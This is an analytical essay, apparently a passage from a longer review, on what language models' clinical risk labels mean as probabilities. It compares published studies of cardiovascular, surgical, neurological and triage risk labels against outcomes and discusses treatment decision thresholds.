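If risks are spread evenly across the High band for ages 50 to 69, a model that is always 2 percentage points too low will mislabel everyone whose risk is between 5% and 7%, or 40% of the band. On a scale cut into equal thirds, the same error would mislabel only about 6% of the top band. A constant error of 2 percentage points adds only 0.0004 to the Brier score. A model can therefore have a poor kappa even when its probabilities are quite accurate, which is a reason to save the probability along with the label.

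A model can also estimate the risk correctly but apply the thresholds for the wrong age band. A risk of 4% is High at age 49 but Low-to-moderate at 50. The review defends separate thresholds on the grounds that risk rises with age, so a single cut-off would lead to treating too many older people and too few younger ones. A model might also use a different set of bands, since a 55-year-old with a 6% risk is High in this guideline but Moderate in the EAS bands described earlier.

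The models' labels also often disagreed with their numbers. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Grok-3 gave a number every time SCORE2 applied, and the label did not match the number in 25%, 22.5% and 32.5% of those answers, respectively. In the mismatched cases, software would record a different risk depending on whether it read the label or the number.

Ferreira Santos and colleagues report an even worse match for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with agreement in only 15 of 40 answers. The model's main error was deciding that SCORE2 did not apply in 22 of the 40. In the 18 answers where it gave a number, the label usually agreed.

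### Leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code

To find out where the errors arose, the researchers put the variables that each model had extracted into a spreadsheet containing the SCORE2 equation and thresholds. For the 20 patients to whom SCORE2 applied, the models' own labels had kappas between 0.15 and 0.61, while the spreadsheet's labels had kappas between 0.85 and 0.90. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest model, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, nearly matching GPT-4o. Nearly all the errors therefore arose after the models had extracted the variables from the note.

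The spreadsheet's task was easier because the researchers gave it only patients who were eligible for SCORE2. A working system would also have to recognise patients who are not. Six models had the same kappa of 0.90, which suggests that the remaining disagreements depended more on the patient than on the model.

Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, tried a similar division of labour on the records of 255 real patients at a German heart centre. They tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on calculating three scores. Two were simple sums of points for the risks of stroke and bleeding in people with an irregular heartbeat. The third, EuroSCORE II, uses logistic regression to estimate the risk of death from heart surgery.

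When the models both extracted the facts and calculated the scores, their average agreement with expert reviewers was 0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. When they only extracted the facts, following detailed instructions from cardiologists, and code calculated the scores, agreement rose to 0.78. For the scores that the patients' own doctors had recorded, agreement with the expert reviewers was only 0.31.

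The models' arithmetic errors explain part of this gain. For EuroSCORE II, five of the six models gave a final score that matched their own list of components in at most 15.8% of cases. For the simpler stroke score, all six matched in more than 97% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the others on EuroSCORE II, so this weakness may be disappearing.

The instructions probably mattered at least as much as the code. When the models looked up definitions in published papers instead of following the cardiologists' instructions, agreement was only 0.39, even though code still calculated the scores. Without precise instructions, models tended to use the everyday meaning of a medical term. For example, they often gave a point for hypertension in the bleeding score to patients whose blood pressure was under control, although the score requires a systolic pressure above 160. A hospital that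 adds a calculator but leaves the definitions vague may therefore gain very little.

### A right label with the wrong number behind it

In a Swiss study, the labels looked much better than the numbers. *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis* (Garin, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used the files of 231 patients with a badly narrowed heart valve. A team of specialists had assessed each patient's operative risk, which helps doctors decide between open surgery and a valve delivered through a catheter.

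Twelve models running on a laptop calculated EuroSCORE II with average errors of 5.4 to 16.5 percentage points, compared with the team's figures. The patients' average score was only 4.35%, so answering 0% for everyone would have given an average error of 4.35 points, lower than that of any of the twelve models. Garin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that language models calculated the score accurately, partly because the models' values were on average only 1.42 points below the team's, although errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average.

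GPT-4o assigned the risk labels from a summary of each case and the relevant part of the European guideline. It agreed with the team on low versus non-low risk in 90% of cases without the EuroSCORE II value and 82% with it. Even a system that never answered "low" would have agreed with the team most of the time, because the team chose the catheter procedure, which is meant for higher-risk patients, in 73% of cases.

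A risk label can be correct even when the model miscalculates the score, because each label covers a range of scores. The study's simple threshold rule treated any EuroSCORE II above 8% as high risk, so a model that calculates 25% for a patient whose true score is 12% still gets the label right. A label can also be correct without depending on the score. The specialists considered frailty, anatomy and the patient's wishes as well as the score, and GPT-4o agreed with them best without seeing the score. A correct label doesn't justify attaching a probability to it in either case.

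When Garin and colleagues ran the official formula in ordinary code, its results still averaged 1.88 points below the team's figures. The specialists may have made mistakes, as the German doctors did, but the formula also depends on what the models extract, so their extraction errors carry into the score. Some scanned forms came out as "x Yes x No", and all twelve models then recorded the condition as present instead of missing. The models recorded abnormal blood fats in 185 patients, while a manual check found them in 110.

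### Grades that models avoid

Expert grades can also show whether a model uses the whole scale. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, asked four models to grade drawings from a common test for dementia, in which patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Grades run from 0, for a drawing nobody could recognise as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one. The 597 drawings included about 100 for each grade.

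GPT-5 came within one grade of the human score for 92% of the drawings, about as often as the best vision model the researchers had trained for the task. But its grades tended towards the middle of the scale. Of the 100 drawings with a human score of 5, GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 22 and a 4 to 60, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to just 3. Of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57. The trained vision model did not show this tendency, but GPT-5 showed it again on a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

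GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that the human graders had given a 4, so more than half of its 5s were higher than the human grade.

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to get GPT-5 to use the extreme grades more often. Showing it five examples of each grade raised its accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52%, but on the worst only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical language from the prompt, in case it was causing cautious grades, cut accuracy on the best drawings to 5%. The researchers suspect that models learn to avoid extreme ratings from training on human preferences, because people avoid them too, but they did not test this.

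If models treat risk labels the same way, they will use Low and High too rarely, which will make any fixed conversion less accurate. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the model labelled 700 Low, 200 Moderate and 100 High, with event rates of 3%, 15% and 49%. Suppose another model moves half of the Low patients and 60 of the High ones into Moderate at random. Moderate now has 610 patients and an event rate of 11.5%, but the table still converts it to 50%. The part of the Brier score due to wrong numbers rises from 0.050 to 0.102. The labels are also less informative, because even with the right numbers they would improve the Brier score by only 0.008 over predicting the base rate for everyone, compared with 0.019 before.

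A model would probably not pick those patients at random. If it reserved "High" for the most extreme cases, the event rate under that label would rise above 49%. So the right probability for each label depends on how often the model uses it, and the band's definition doesn't include that frequency.

The audit used clock drawings rather than forecasts or risk labels, but a similar pull towards the middle might explain some of the underestimation in the cardiovascular study. That study had 12 patients in the Very high class, where any error is an underestimate, and only 5 in the lowest class, where any error is an overestimate. A test with equal numbers in each class would help distinguish a general tendency to underestimate risk from underuse of the top label.

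### When the guideline's own estimate is wrong

A model could match every guideline label and still give poor forecasts, because the guideline's equation may not fit the population. *Validation of the European SCORE2 algorithm* (Maung, Trichia and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,216 people in Porto for an average of 8.8 years. Cardiovascular events occurred in 1.1% of the people SCORE2 put in the lowest class, 3.5% of the High group and 9.0% of the Very high group. The labels ranked people correctly, but SCORE2 substantially overestimated the risk in the higher classes. The size of the error is uncertain because there were only 60 events and less than ten years of follow-up.

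In the Netherlands, by contrast, SCORE2 underestimated risk. Kist, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *SCORE2 cardiovascular risk prediction models in an ethnic and socioeconomic diverse population*, studied 155,000 people around The Hague. SCORE2 predicted 5,495 events, but 6,966 occurred. Men of Surinamese origin with the lowest incomes had 2.5 times as many events as predicted, so the same label stood for quite different risks within one area. Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, found that SCORE2 slightly overestimated risk in UK Biobank, whose volunteers are healthier than the general population.

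EuroSCORE II has the same problem. It predicted about 31 deaths among the bypass patients in *Factors Associated with Hospital Length of Stay After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting*, but 44 died. Across 42 populations, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of mortality risk prediction models* found about 12% more deaths than the score predicted. By the review's estimates, deaths in a new population could range from less than half to nearly three times the predicted number.

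The cardiovascular study thus shows that the models underestimated risk relative to SCORE2, but not necessarily relative to what will happen to patients. A model that put everyone 2 points below SCORE2 would get a poor kappa wherever its patients lived. Its forecasts might be more accurate than SCORE2's for high-risk patients in Porto, but they would be even less accurate than SCORE2's in The Hague.

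## Patient studies that compare labels with outcomes

Measuring what a model's label means for patients requires knowing how many patients got the label, how many of them had the event, and over what period. Few studies of language models publish all three. In the most useful study so far, a model gave both a label and a probability for the same patients, and the published percentages are detailed enough to calculate the event rate among patients labeled "Low".

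### Forecasting a complication of brain haemorrhage

Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, studied 216 intensive care patients at a Turkish hospital who had bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm. Some of these patients develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, in which part of the brain gets too little blood, usually between three and 14 days after the bleed. A panel of three doctors who had not seen the forecasts decided that 60 patients had developed it and 141 had not. The main analysis leaves out the other 15 cases, which the panel could not settle, so the base rate was 60 of 201, or 29.9%.

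The researchers used GPT-5.5 Thinking through the ChatGPT website, with a prompt in Turkish. They asked about each patient in three separate chats, giving the model data from day 1 in the first, days 1 and 3 in the second, and days 1, 3 and 5 in the third. Each answer contained a risk label (low, moderate or high), a probability from 0 to 100%, and the model's confidence in its estimate.

Two intensive care specialists assessed the same data and also gave a risk label. To spare them fatigue, Ay and colleagues let them choose among four ranges (0 to 25%, 26 to 50%, 51 to 75% and 76 to 100%) instead of asking for an exact percentage, and scored the ranges as 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5%. The specialists never gave those four numbers, just as the model in the readmission example never gave 50%, and Ay and colleagues sensibly treat their results on the specialists' calibration as exploratory.

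| AUC | Day 1 | Days 1 and 3 | Days 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, exact probabilities | 0.703 | 0.709 | 0.747 |
| Model, four bands | 0.666 | 0.688 | 0.724 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.724 | 0.728 | 0.764 |
| Specialist 2 | 0.712 | 0.725 | 0.738 |

### What the four bands cost

The study mainly tested whether the model was "non-inferior" to each specialist, meaning that its AUC was not worse by more than 0.10, a margin fixed in advance. The model passed if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in AUC lay above −0.10. With its exact probabilities, it passed against both specialists in all three phases.

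That comparison favoured the model because it could use 101 values while the specialists had four. So Ay and colleagues put the model's probabilities into the same four bands and repeated the test. The model still passed in the second and third phases but failed in the first. Its day-1 difference from Specialist 1 went from −0.021 to −0.058, with an interval from −0.109 to −0.012. The interval crosses the margin and excludes zero, so with the same four bands, the model ranked patients significantly worse than Specialist 1 on day 1.

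Banding lowers the AUC by turning correctly ranked pairs into ties. If the model gives 45% to a patient who develops the complication and 28% to one who doesn't, it has ranked the pair correctly. Banding puts both patients in the 26 to 50% band, so the pair gets only half credit. Banding also turns wrongly ranked pairs into ties, which raises the AUC. If the differences inside the bands had been pure noise, the two effects would have roughly cancelled.

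The study has 60 × 141 = 8,460 pairs of one patient with the complication and one without. The AUC fell by 0.037 on day 1, which means that among the pairs that became ties, the model had ranked about 630 more correctly than wrongly. Its finer distinctions therefore carried some information about these patients. The AUC fell less in the later phases (by 0.021 and 0.023). The researchers recalculated the AUC but not the Brier score, so the result can't be compared directly with the losses in the forecasting tournaments.

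We also can't tell how the specialists would have done with exact percentages. The researchers made the comparison equal by converting the model's answers to a coarser scale, but experienced doctors might have benefited from a finer scale too.

Even the unbanded AUCs are modest. SEBES, a score that grades brain swelling on an early scan, had an AUC of 0.716, and the model did not significantly beat it in any phase. The model's apparent improvement to 0.747 came partly from 16 patients who already had documented signs of the complication by day 5, so their third "forecast" partly described their current condition. Among the 185 patients without such signs, the AUCs were 0.706, 0.700 and 0.710, so four extra days of data made almost no difference.

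### The model's own probabilities

To test calibration, Ay and colleagues fitted a line between the forecasts and the outcomes, with both on the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds):

log-odds of the event = intercept + slope × log-odds of the forecast

Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A negative intercept means that the forecasts are too high, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme.

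| Phase | Brier score | Slope (95% interval) | Intercept (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.187 | 0.807 (0.436 to 1.178) | −0.037 (−0.363 to 0.290) |
| Days 1 and 3 | 0.189 | 0.897 (0.505 to 1.289) | −0.240 (−0.565 to 0.085) |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 0.183 | 0.969 (0.590 to 1.348) | −0.348 (−0.677 to −0.019) |

Only the last intercept is clearly different from its ideal value. When the model's forecast was 50% in the third phase, the complication occurred in about 41% of cases. The overestimate was probably larger for patients who had shown no signs by day 5. Leaving out the 16 who had would lower the event rate from 29.9% to 23.8%, and the average forecast would be unlikely to fall as far. The slopes look good, but their intervals are wide. The true slope on day 1 could be below 0.5, which would mean the forecasts were seriously overconfident.

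These forecasts are still much better calibrated than MedJev's unaltered forecasts of death in hospital. The higher base rate may have helped, since a model that tends to give middling probabilities will be less far off when the event is common. But giving every patient the base rate of 29.9% would have produced a Brier score of 0.209, and the model improved on that by only 10 to 13%.

The cut-offs that best separated the two groups of patients support the same conclusion. If forecasts are well calibrated, the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity should lie near the base rate. Here it was 32 to 35%. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked an OpenAI model only for numbers, and the best cut-offs were 74 to 88%, although 19.7% of patients died.

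### The event rate under "Low"

The main article doesn't list events by label, but we can calculate the rate for "Low" from its percentages. The 60 patients with the complication had three assessments each, and the model labelled 12 of these 180 assessments Low (seven in the first phase, three in the second and two in the third). The 141 patients without it had 423 assessments, and the model labelled 30.5% of them (129) Low. That makes 141 Low assessments in total, of which 12 (8.5%) were for patients who had the complication.

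Another published figure gives the same total, since the model labelled 21.8% of all 648 assessments Low, which is 141. Those 648 include the patients whom the panel could not classify, so none of these patients, who were the sickest in the study, was labelled Low.

The 8.5% rate would have a 95% interval of about 5 to 14% if it came from 141 independent patients. The real uncertainty is larger because some patients were assessed more than once, and the 12 missed cases could come from as few as seven patients. The rate also applies only to patients still in follow-up on day 5, because the researchers excluded 13 who had died or been declared brain-dead by then.

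Subtracting the Low assessments leaves 462 labelled Moderate or High, with 168 events (36.4%). The main article doesn't separate these two labels or give the probabilities that accompanied each label. It does give the sensitivity and specificity of the model's probabilities at the best cut-offs, which imply that 310 of the 603 probabilities were below the cut-off and that 45 of those 310 were for patients who had the event. If every Low assessment came with a probability below the cut-off, which seems likely, the assessments divide as follows.

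| Model's answer | Assessments | Events | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 141 | 12 | 8.5% |
| Moderate or High, probability below the cut-off | 169 | 33 | 19.5% |
| Moderate or High, probability at or above it | 293 | 135 | 46.1% |

The middle row shows a problem with converting labels by equal thirds. In at least 169 assessments, the model gave a probability below about a third but still chose Moderate or High. Unless nearly all of those probabilities were 33 or 34%, the model started using Moderate well below the one-third cutoff.

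If a hospital had kept only the labels and converted them to 17%, 50% and 83%, its figure for Low would have been twice the event rate. For Moderate and High together, the average forecast would have been at least 50%, while the event rate was 36.4%. That is an average overestimate of at least 13.6 points on three-quarters of the assessments. The model's own probabilities had no average error that large, so the hospital would have replaced a usable forecast with a worse one.

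### Why the model missed fewer cases

In the study, "false reassurance" means giving a Low label to a patient who later develops the complication. Among patients who developed it, the model gave a Low label in 6.7% of its assessments, compared with 13.9% for Specialist 1 and 20.0% for Specialist 2. A hospital might conclude from these figures that the model is better than the specialists at spotting danger.

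But a model can reduce false reassurance just by using "Low" less often. Among assessments of patients without the complication, the model labelled only 30.5% "Low", while the specialists labelled about 53% "Low". Ay and colleagues conclude that the model had a more cautious threshold, not better discrimination. The AUCs of the exact probabilities, which don't depend on the threshold for "Low", support this. The model's AUC was lower than both specialists' in every phase except the third, when it was higher than Specialist 2's by a statistically insignificant 0.009.

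If 300 of 1,000 assessed patients will have the complication, then at the published rates the model would label 20 of those 300 Low, and a specialist would label about 51 of them Low. The more cautious model would therefore catch about 31 more cases, but it would also give Moderate or High to about 158 more of the 700 patients who will stay well. That is roughly five extra patients to watch closely for each extra case caught. This trade-off may be worthwhile for a complication that can kill, but a specialist could make a similar one by being more cautious.

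The specialists' labels also corresponded to different risks than the model's. If we use the approximate 53%, the event rate under "Low" was about 12% for the specialists and 8.5% for the model. Under all other labels combined, it was about 43% for the specialists and 36.4% for the model. A hospital that stores doctors' and models' labels in the same field of the record shouldn't convert them with the same table.

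### Repeating the question

An event rate measured for "Low" is useful only if the model keeps applying the word to the same kinds of patient. Ay and colleagues repeated all three phases twice for 20 of the patients, in new chats, and compared all three sets of answers. Agreement on the labels was high. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several ratings and corrects for chance, was 0.887. The probabilities for the same case differed by 3.9 points on average, and their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when repeated answers are identical, was 0.968.

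Differences of about 4 points are small compared with the errors that midpoints would introduce, so there is little reason here to think the label is more stable than the number. The third part of the answer, the confidence, was much less repeatable, with a correlation of 0.527, and it was not very informative. The model's average confidence was about 74% when its prediction was right and 73% when it was wrong, and about a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of 75% or more were wrong.

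The test covers only a short period in May 2026. The ChatGPT website showed the name "GPT-5.5 Thinking" but no fixed version number, so OpenAI could have changed the underlying model later without users noticing. A hospital that measures its own event rates would have to recheck them periodically.

### A Brier score made from categories

In *Trajectory-aware risk stratification of oral lichen planus*, Hassanein, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.2 the records of 300 Egyptian patients with a chronic inflammation of the mouth that occasionally becomes cancerous. The model labelled each patient's risk low, moderate or high. Three specialists reviewed the same records, and their majority view served as the correct label.

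The paper includes the full table of the model's labels against the experts', which most studies omit. The experts reported that 41 of the 66 patients they labelled High had dysplasia (abnormal cells that can precede cancer), and their definitions of Low and Moderate excluded it. The paper doesn't report how many of those 41 patients the model labelled Low, Moderate or High, but the table limits what those numbers can be.

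| Model's label | Patients | Experts' Low | Experts' Moderate | Experts' High | Possible number with dysplasia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 130 | 73 | 56 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Moderate | 117 | 0 | 104 | 13 | 0 to 13 |
| High | 53 | 0 | 1 | 52 | 27 to 41 |

Between 51% and 77% of the patients whom the model labelled High had dysplasia, compared with at most 11% of those labelled Moderate and 1% of those labelled Low. The records covered at least two years of follow-up and included later photographs and biopsy reports, from which the researchers had removed only explicit mentions of dysplasia and its grade. The model was therefore identifying outcomes that had already occurred, so these percentages are unsuitable for forecasting what will happen to a new patient.

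Hassanein and colleagues also report a Brier score of 0.172, which they describe as a relatively low prediction error. The model had given no probabilities, so they coded the three labels as numbers, and they rightly warn that the result does not measure calibration. It is unclear whether it measures much else, because the article doesn't state the codes. If Low were 0, Moderate 0.5 and High 1, the score for predicting the experts' High would be 0.104. A constant forecast of 22%, the share of patients whom the experts labelled High, would score 0.172, the same as the published figure. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that readers can learn little from the score without knowing how it was calculated.

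Of the model's 71 wrong labels, 70 were too low, mostly Low for patients the experts had rated Moderate. Hassanein and colleagues suggest that the small number of high-risk patients in their data may have caused this. That seems unlikely, because they did not train the model on these data, so it had no information about how common each class was. This model used Low for 43% of patients, while the one in the brain haemorrhage study used it for 22% of assessments and was more cautious than the doctors. Both models came from OpenAI, but no single correction for "Low" would suit both results.

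### Categories made from readmission counts

Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, had five models label the readmission risk of 300 patients from the MIMIC-IV hospital database as low, medium or high. They knew how many times each patient was readmitted, but they used these counts to define the correct labels rather than to convert the models' labels into probabilities. Patients at or below the 25th percentile of readmission counts were classed as low risk, those above the 75th as high, and the rest as medium.

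Among the three older models, ChatGPT-4 was right for 33% of patients, Gemini 1.5 for 40.7% and Llama 3.1 for 41.3%. Of the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 was right for 70.6% and DeepSeek-R1 for 72.6%.

The cut-points make these percentages hard to interpret. Half of the 300 patients had only one admission and therefore no readmissions, so the 25th percentile was zero and the Low category contained all 150 of them. A program that labelled everyone Low would have been right for 50% of patients, more than any of the three older models. DeepSeek-R1's 72.6% also seems inconsistent with its reported F1 score of 0.42. With 150 patients in Low, a model that is right about 218 of the 300 must have an F1 score, averaged over the three categories, of at least 0.47. One of the two reported figures may be wrong, or the researchers may have averaged over an additional category.

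The categories also reflect how often patients were readmitted over whatever period the database covered, rather than their probability of readmission. Patients in the true Low category had no recorded readmissions. Everyone in Medium and High had at least one, and those in High were readmitted more often. A model that used "high risk" to mean a high chance of at least one readmission would therefore be penalised for labelling a Medium patient High, even though that patient was readmitted.

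The published results don't show how many patients with each label were readmitted, so readers can't calculate an event rate per label. The researchers could easily do so, since they have each model's labels and each patient's readmission count. They would only need to determine whether each patient was readmitted within a fixed period, such as 30 days.

### Survival in two risk groups

In *SCRIPT* (2026), Loeffler, Reitsam and colleagues compared a language model's risk labels with patient deaths. They gave the open model Llama 3.3 70B pathology reports on cancers of the bowel, stomach and liver, and asked it to assign each patient to a low-risk or high-risk survival group. Among 613 patients with bowel cancer, the model labelled 313 high-risk and 300 low-risk.

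The high-risk group's hazard ratio for death from any cause was 2.77, meaning that at any given time its death rate was about 2.77 times that of the low-risk group. For death from the cancer itself, the ratio was 5.85. The ratios for death from any cause were smaller in stomach cancer (1.62) and liver cancer (1.50).

A hazard ratio compares two groups but doesn't give the risk in either, so the same ratio is compatible with different probabilities of death for patients labeled "high-risk". If 5% of the low-risk group died within five years, a constant hazard ratio of 2.77 would imply that 13% of the high-risk group died in that time. If 20% of the low-risk group died, the same ratio would imply that 46% of the high-risk group did.

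The text of the paper doesn't give the number of deaths in each group, but a reader could use its survival curves to estimate the share of each group that died within, say, five years. This would give a rough estimate of the actual event rate for each label. The reader would have to choose the period because the prompt didn't mention one.

The label may also add little to what doctors already know. It correlated at 0.59 with the cancer's stage, which pathology reports largely determine. When Loeffler and colleagues added the label to a model that used age, tumour stage and other standard facts, the C-index (a version of the AUC for survival times) rose from 0.696 to 0.702 for death from any cause and from 0.688 to 0.701 for survival without progression of the cancer. Only the second improvement was statistically significant.

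### Emergency, bleeding and suicide studies

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) had seven models assign one of five urgency levels to 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. They compared these levels with the ones the hospital's doctors had assigned, but did not follow the patients afterwards. So even with this many patients, the results can't show how often a patient whom a model put in a less urgent level went on to deteriorate.

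The models also predicted whether each patient needed admission, which is closer to an outcome, although doctors made that decision. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly identified about 75% of the admitted patients and 76% of those not admitted, which gives its "admit" answer a likelihood ratio of about 3.1. Qwen 3 correctly identified 79% and 57%, which gives a ratio of about 1.8. In a department that admits 30% of its patients, an "admit" answer would mean a 57% chance of admission if it came from Claude and 44% if it came from Qwen.

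A rate calculated from published sensitivities may also not be an event rate. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Clinical Management of Patients* (2026), Rajabnia, Davoodi and colleagues asked five models to label 384 patients with bleeding in the upper digestive tract as high or low risk. Of the patients GPT-5 labelled high-risk, 37% were high-risk by the study's standard. That standard was a rule applied to the patients' condition before endoscopy, including low blood pressure, a fast pulse and fainting, so the 37% doesn't measure how often patients later had an event such as death or further bleeding.

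Even that 37% is uncertain because the paper's counts of high-risk patients are inconsistent. The text reports about 106 among the 384 patients, which fits the models' results, but the results for the conventional risk scores imply about 230. It therefore seems that the models and the scores were judged against different standards, although the paper says that the standard was the same.

Some studies of suicide risk can't yield event rates because of their design. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* used 125 invented journal entries, so there were no patient outcomes to compare with the ratings. The models found no risk in 31 entries and the clinicians found none in 55, but there's no way to tell which were right. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* used the records of real US veterans,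 but it used language models to turn clinical notes into numerical inputs for prediction, not to assign risk labels.

In intensive care, researchers have compared language models' predictions with actual deaths, but they usually summarise the results in a single score. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, a review, describes an AUC of 0.85 for ChatGPT-4's predictions of death in hospital after cardiac arrest, and an F1 score of 0.86 for its predictions of death after surgery. Neither score is enough to calculate how many patients died under each answer. For sepsis and falls, no study appears to have published the number of events under each of a language model's labels.

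### How to report a label

Researchers who build conventional prediction models sometimes publish the table that is missing here, which compares risk labels with outcomes. *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury* predicted which heart patients would suffer kidney damage from the dye used in scans of their arteries. The researchers set the cut-offs for four risk labels at a hospital in Dali, China, then applied them unchanged in Baoshan.

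| Label | Dali: patients | Dali: events | Dali: event rate | Baoshan: patients | Baoshan: events | Baoshan: event rate | Baoshan: average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,338 | 24 | 1.8% | 697 | 34 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| Intermediate | 669 | 40 | 6.0% | 365 | 33 | 9.0% | 6.3% |
| High | 402 | 78 | 19.4% | 244 | 46 | 18.9% | 17.5% |
| Very high | 268 | 160 | 59.7% | 233 | 130 | 55.8% | 64.2% |

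At both hospitals, patients with higher risk labels had the complication more often, but patients labeled Low in Baoshan had 2.7 times the risk of those labeled Low in Dali. This is partly because the complication was more common in Baoshan (15.8% against 11.3%). Adjusting Dali's rate for this difference with the likelihood ratio would raise the forecast for Low from 1.8% to 2.6%, about half of the 4.9% observed in Baoshan. The same adjustment would make the forecast for High worse, raising it from 19.4% to 26% when the observed rate was 18.9%.

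## Whether "High" states a probability or calls for action

If only 3% of the patients a model labels High have the event, the label looks badly wrong as a forecast but may still be good advice. A 3% risk of a fatal event is worth acting on if a safe drug can prevent it, while a 30% risk of a mild rash may not be. A doctor could reasonably call the first risk High and the second Low. Software that converts the labels to the midpoints of equal thirds of the probability scale would then store 83% for the fatal event and 17% for the rash, reversing the order of the actual probabilities.

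### How likely is likely enough?

In 1980 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the reasoning. Suppose a patient has the disease with probability p. Treatment brings a benefit B if she has it and does harm H if she doesn't. On average, treating is better than not treating when

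p × B > (1 − p) × H

The two sides are equal at the decision threshold:

threshold = H / (H + B)

If the benefit is 19 times the harm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If the two are equal, it is 50%. For a 3% risk to justify treatment, the benefit must be more than about 32 times the harm.

Wynants and colleagues apply the formula to surgery for ovarian tumours. They roughly estimate that 95% of patients with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is treated, so the benefit of operating on a cancer is 80 points. Unnecessary surgery seriously harms about 5% of women with benign tumours. The threshold is therefore 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. A cut-off of 31% produced the fewest errors in their data, but that count gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary operation. The 31% cut-off would catch only 88% of cancers, compared with 98% at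 the 6% threshold.

Forecasts of future events need a different formula, because the treatment can harm everyone who takes it and usually prevents only some of the events. Djulbegovic and colleagues give the threshold as

threshold = risk of harm from treatment / share of events that treatment prevents

Their example is recurrent blood clots, for which many guidelines call a five-year risk of 3% or less low and a risk above 30% high. Suppose a drug prevents 80% of clots and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients over the same period. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of a clot is above 2.5%, so a "low-risk" patient at 3% should take it. If she considers a bleed twice as bad, the threshold rises to 5% and she should not take it, even though her risk and her label haven't changed.

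### When the threshold falls inside a band

A label is enough to decide whether to act only if the threshold for action lies outside the label's probability band. If Low, Moderate and High each cover a third of the probability scale, a 5% treatment threshold falls inside Low. Patients at 2% and 30% then get the same label, although only the second should be treated. A 50% threshold divides the Moderate band in the same way.

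Sometimes the label is enough to decide on treatment. *The use and drawbacks of risk-grouping in prediction models* describes a patient so averse to cancer that she would accept further treatment at a 5% risk of recurrence, and another so averse to treatment that he would want it only above 35%. If both are in the "intermediate" group, where risks run from 10% to 25%, the first can accept treatment and the second can decline it based on the label alone. Patients in this group need a more precise estimate only if their thresholds lie between 10% and 25%.

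Guideline writers can avoid the problem by placing the boundary for "High" at the threshold for action, but this works for only one decision at a time. Wynants and colleagues note that surgery would typically require a higher predicted risk than a scan, so a single boundary can't suit both.

A model might also move the boundary between labels to suit the decision. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the event rates under Low, Moderate and High were 3%, 15% and 49%. Suppose a doctor adds to the prompt that missing a case would be disastrous, and the model sensibly labels all the Moderate patients High. High now covers 300 patients with 79 events, and its event rate falls from 49% to 26%. The model's estimate of each patient's risk hasn't changed, but a conversion table measured with the old prompt is now wrong. The same kind of caution might explain why the model in the brain haemorrhage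 study used "Low" so rarely.

### Labels that name an action

Some labels are explicitly advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results. The researchers ran each of these 60 cases in 16 versions, varying the patient's race, sex, barriers to care and reassurance from friends or family, and collected 960 answers.

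In 33 of the 64 answers about clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 concerned two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the service missed none of the 128 cases. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

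In the cases it got wrong, the service identified ketoacidosis but labelled it "early" or "mild" and didn't send the patient to hospital. The answer "24 to 48 hours" could reflect either an underestimate of the danger or a correct estimate combined with too high a threshold for an emergency visit.

ChatGPT Health also gave too urgent a label in 83 of 128 answers about patients who could have stayed at home. Most of these labels were one level too urgent, and none sent the patient to an emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the model tends to choose labels near the middle of the scale, which would explain both these unnecessary appointments and the missed emergencies. Reluctance to send people to hospital would explain only the missed emergencies. GPT-5's grades for clock drawings showed the same tendency towards the middle.

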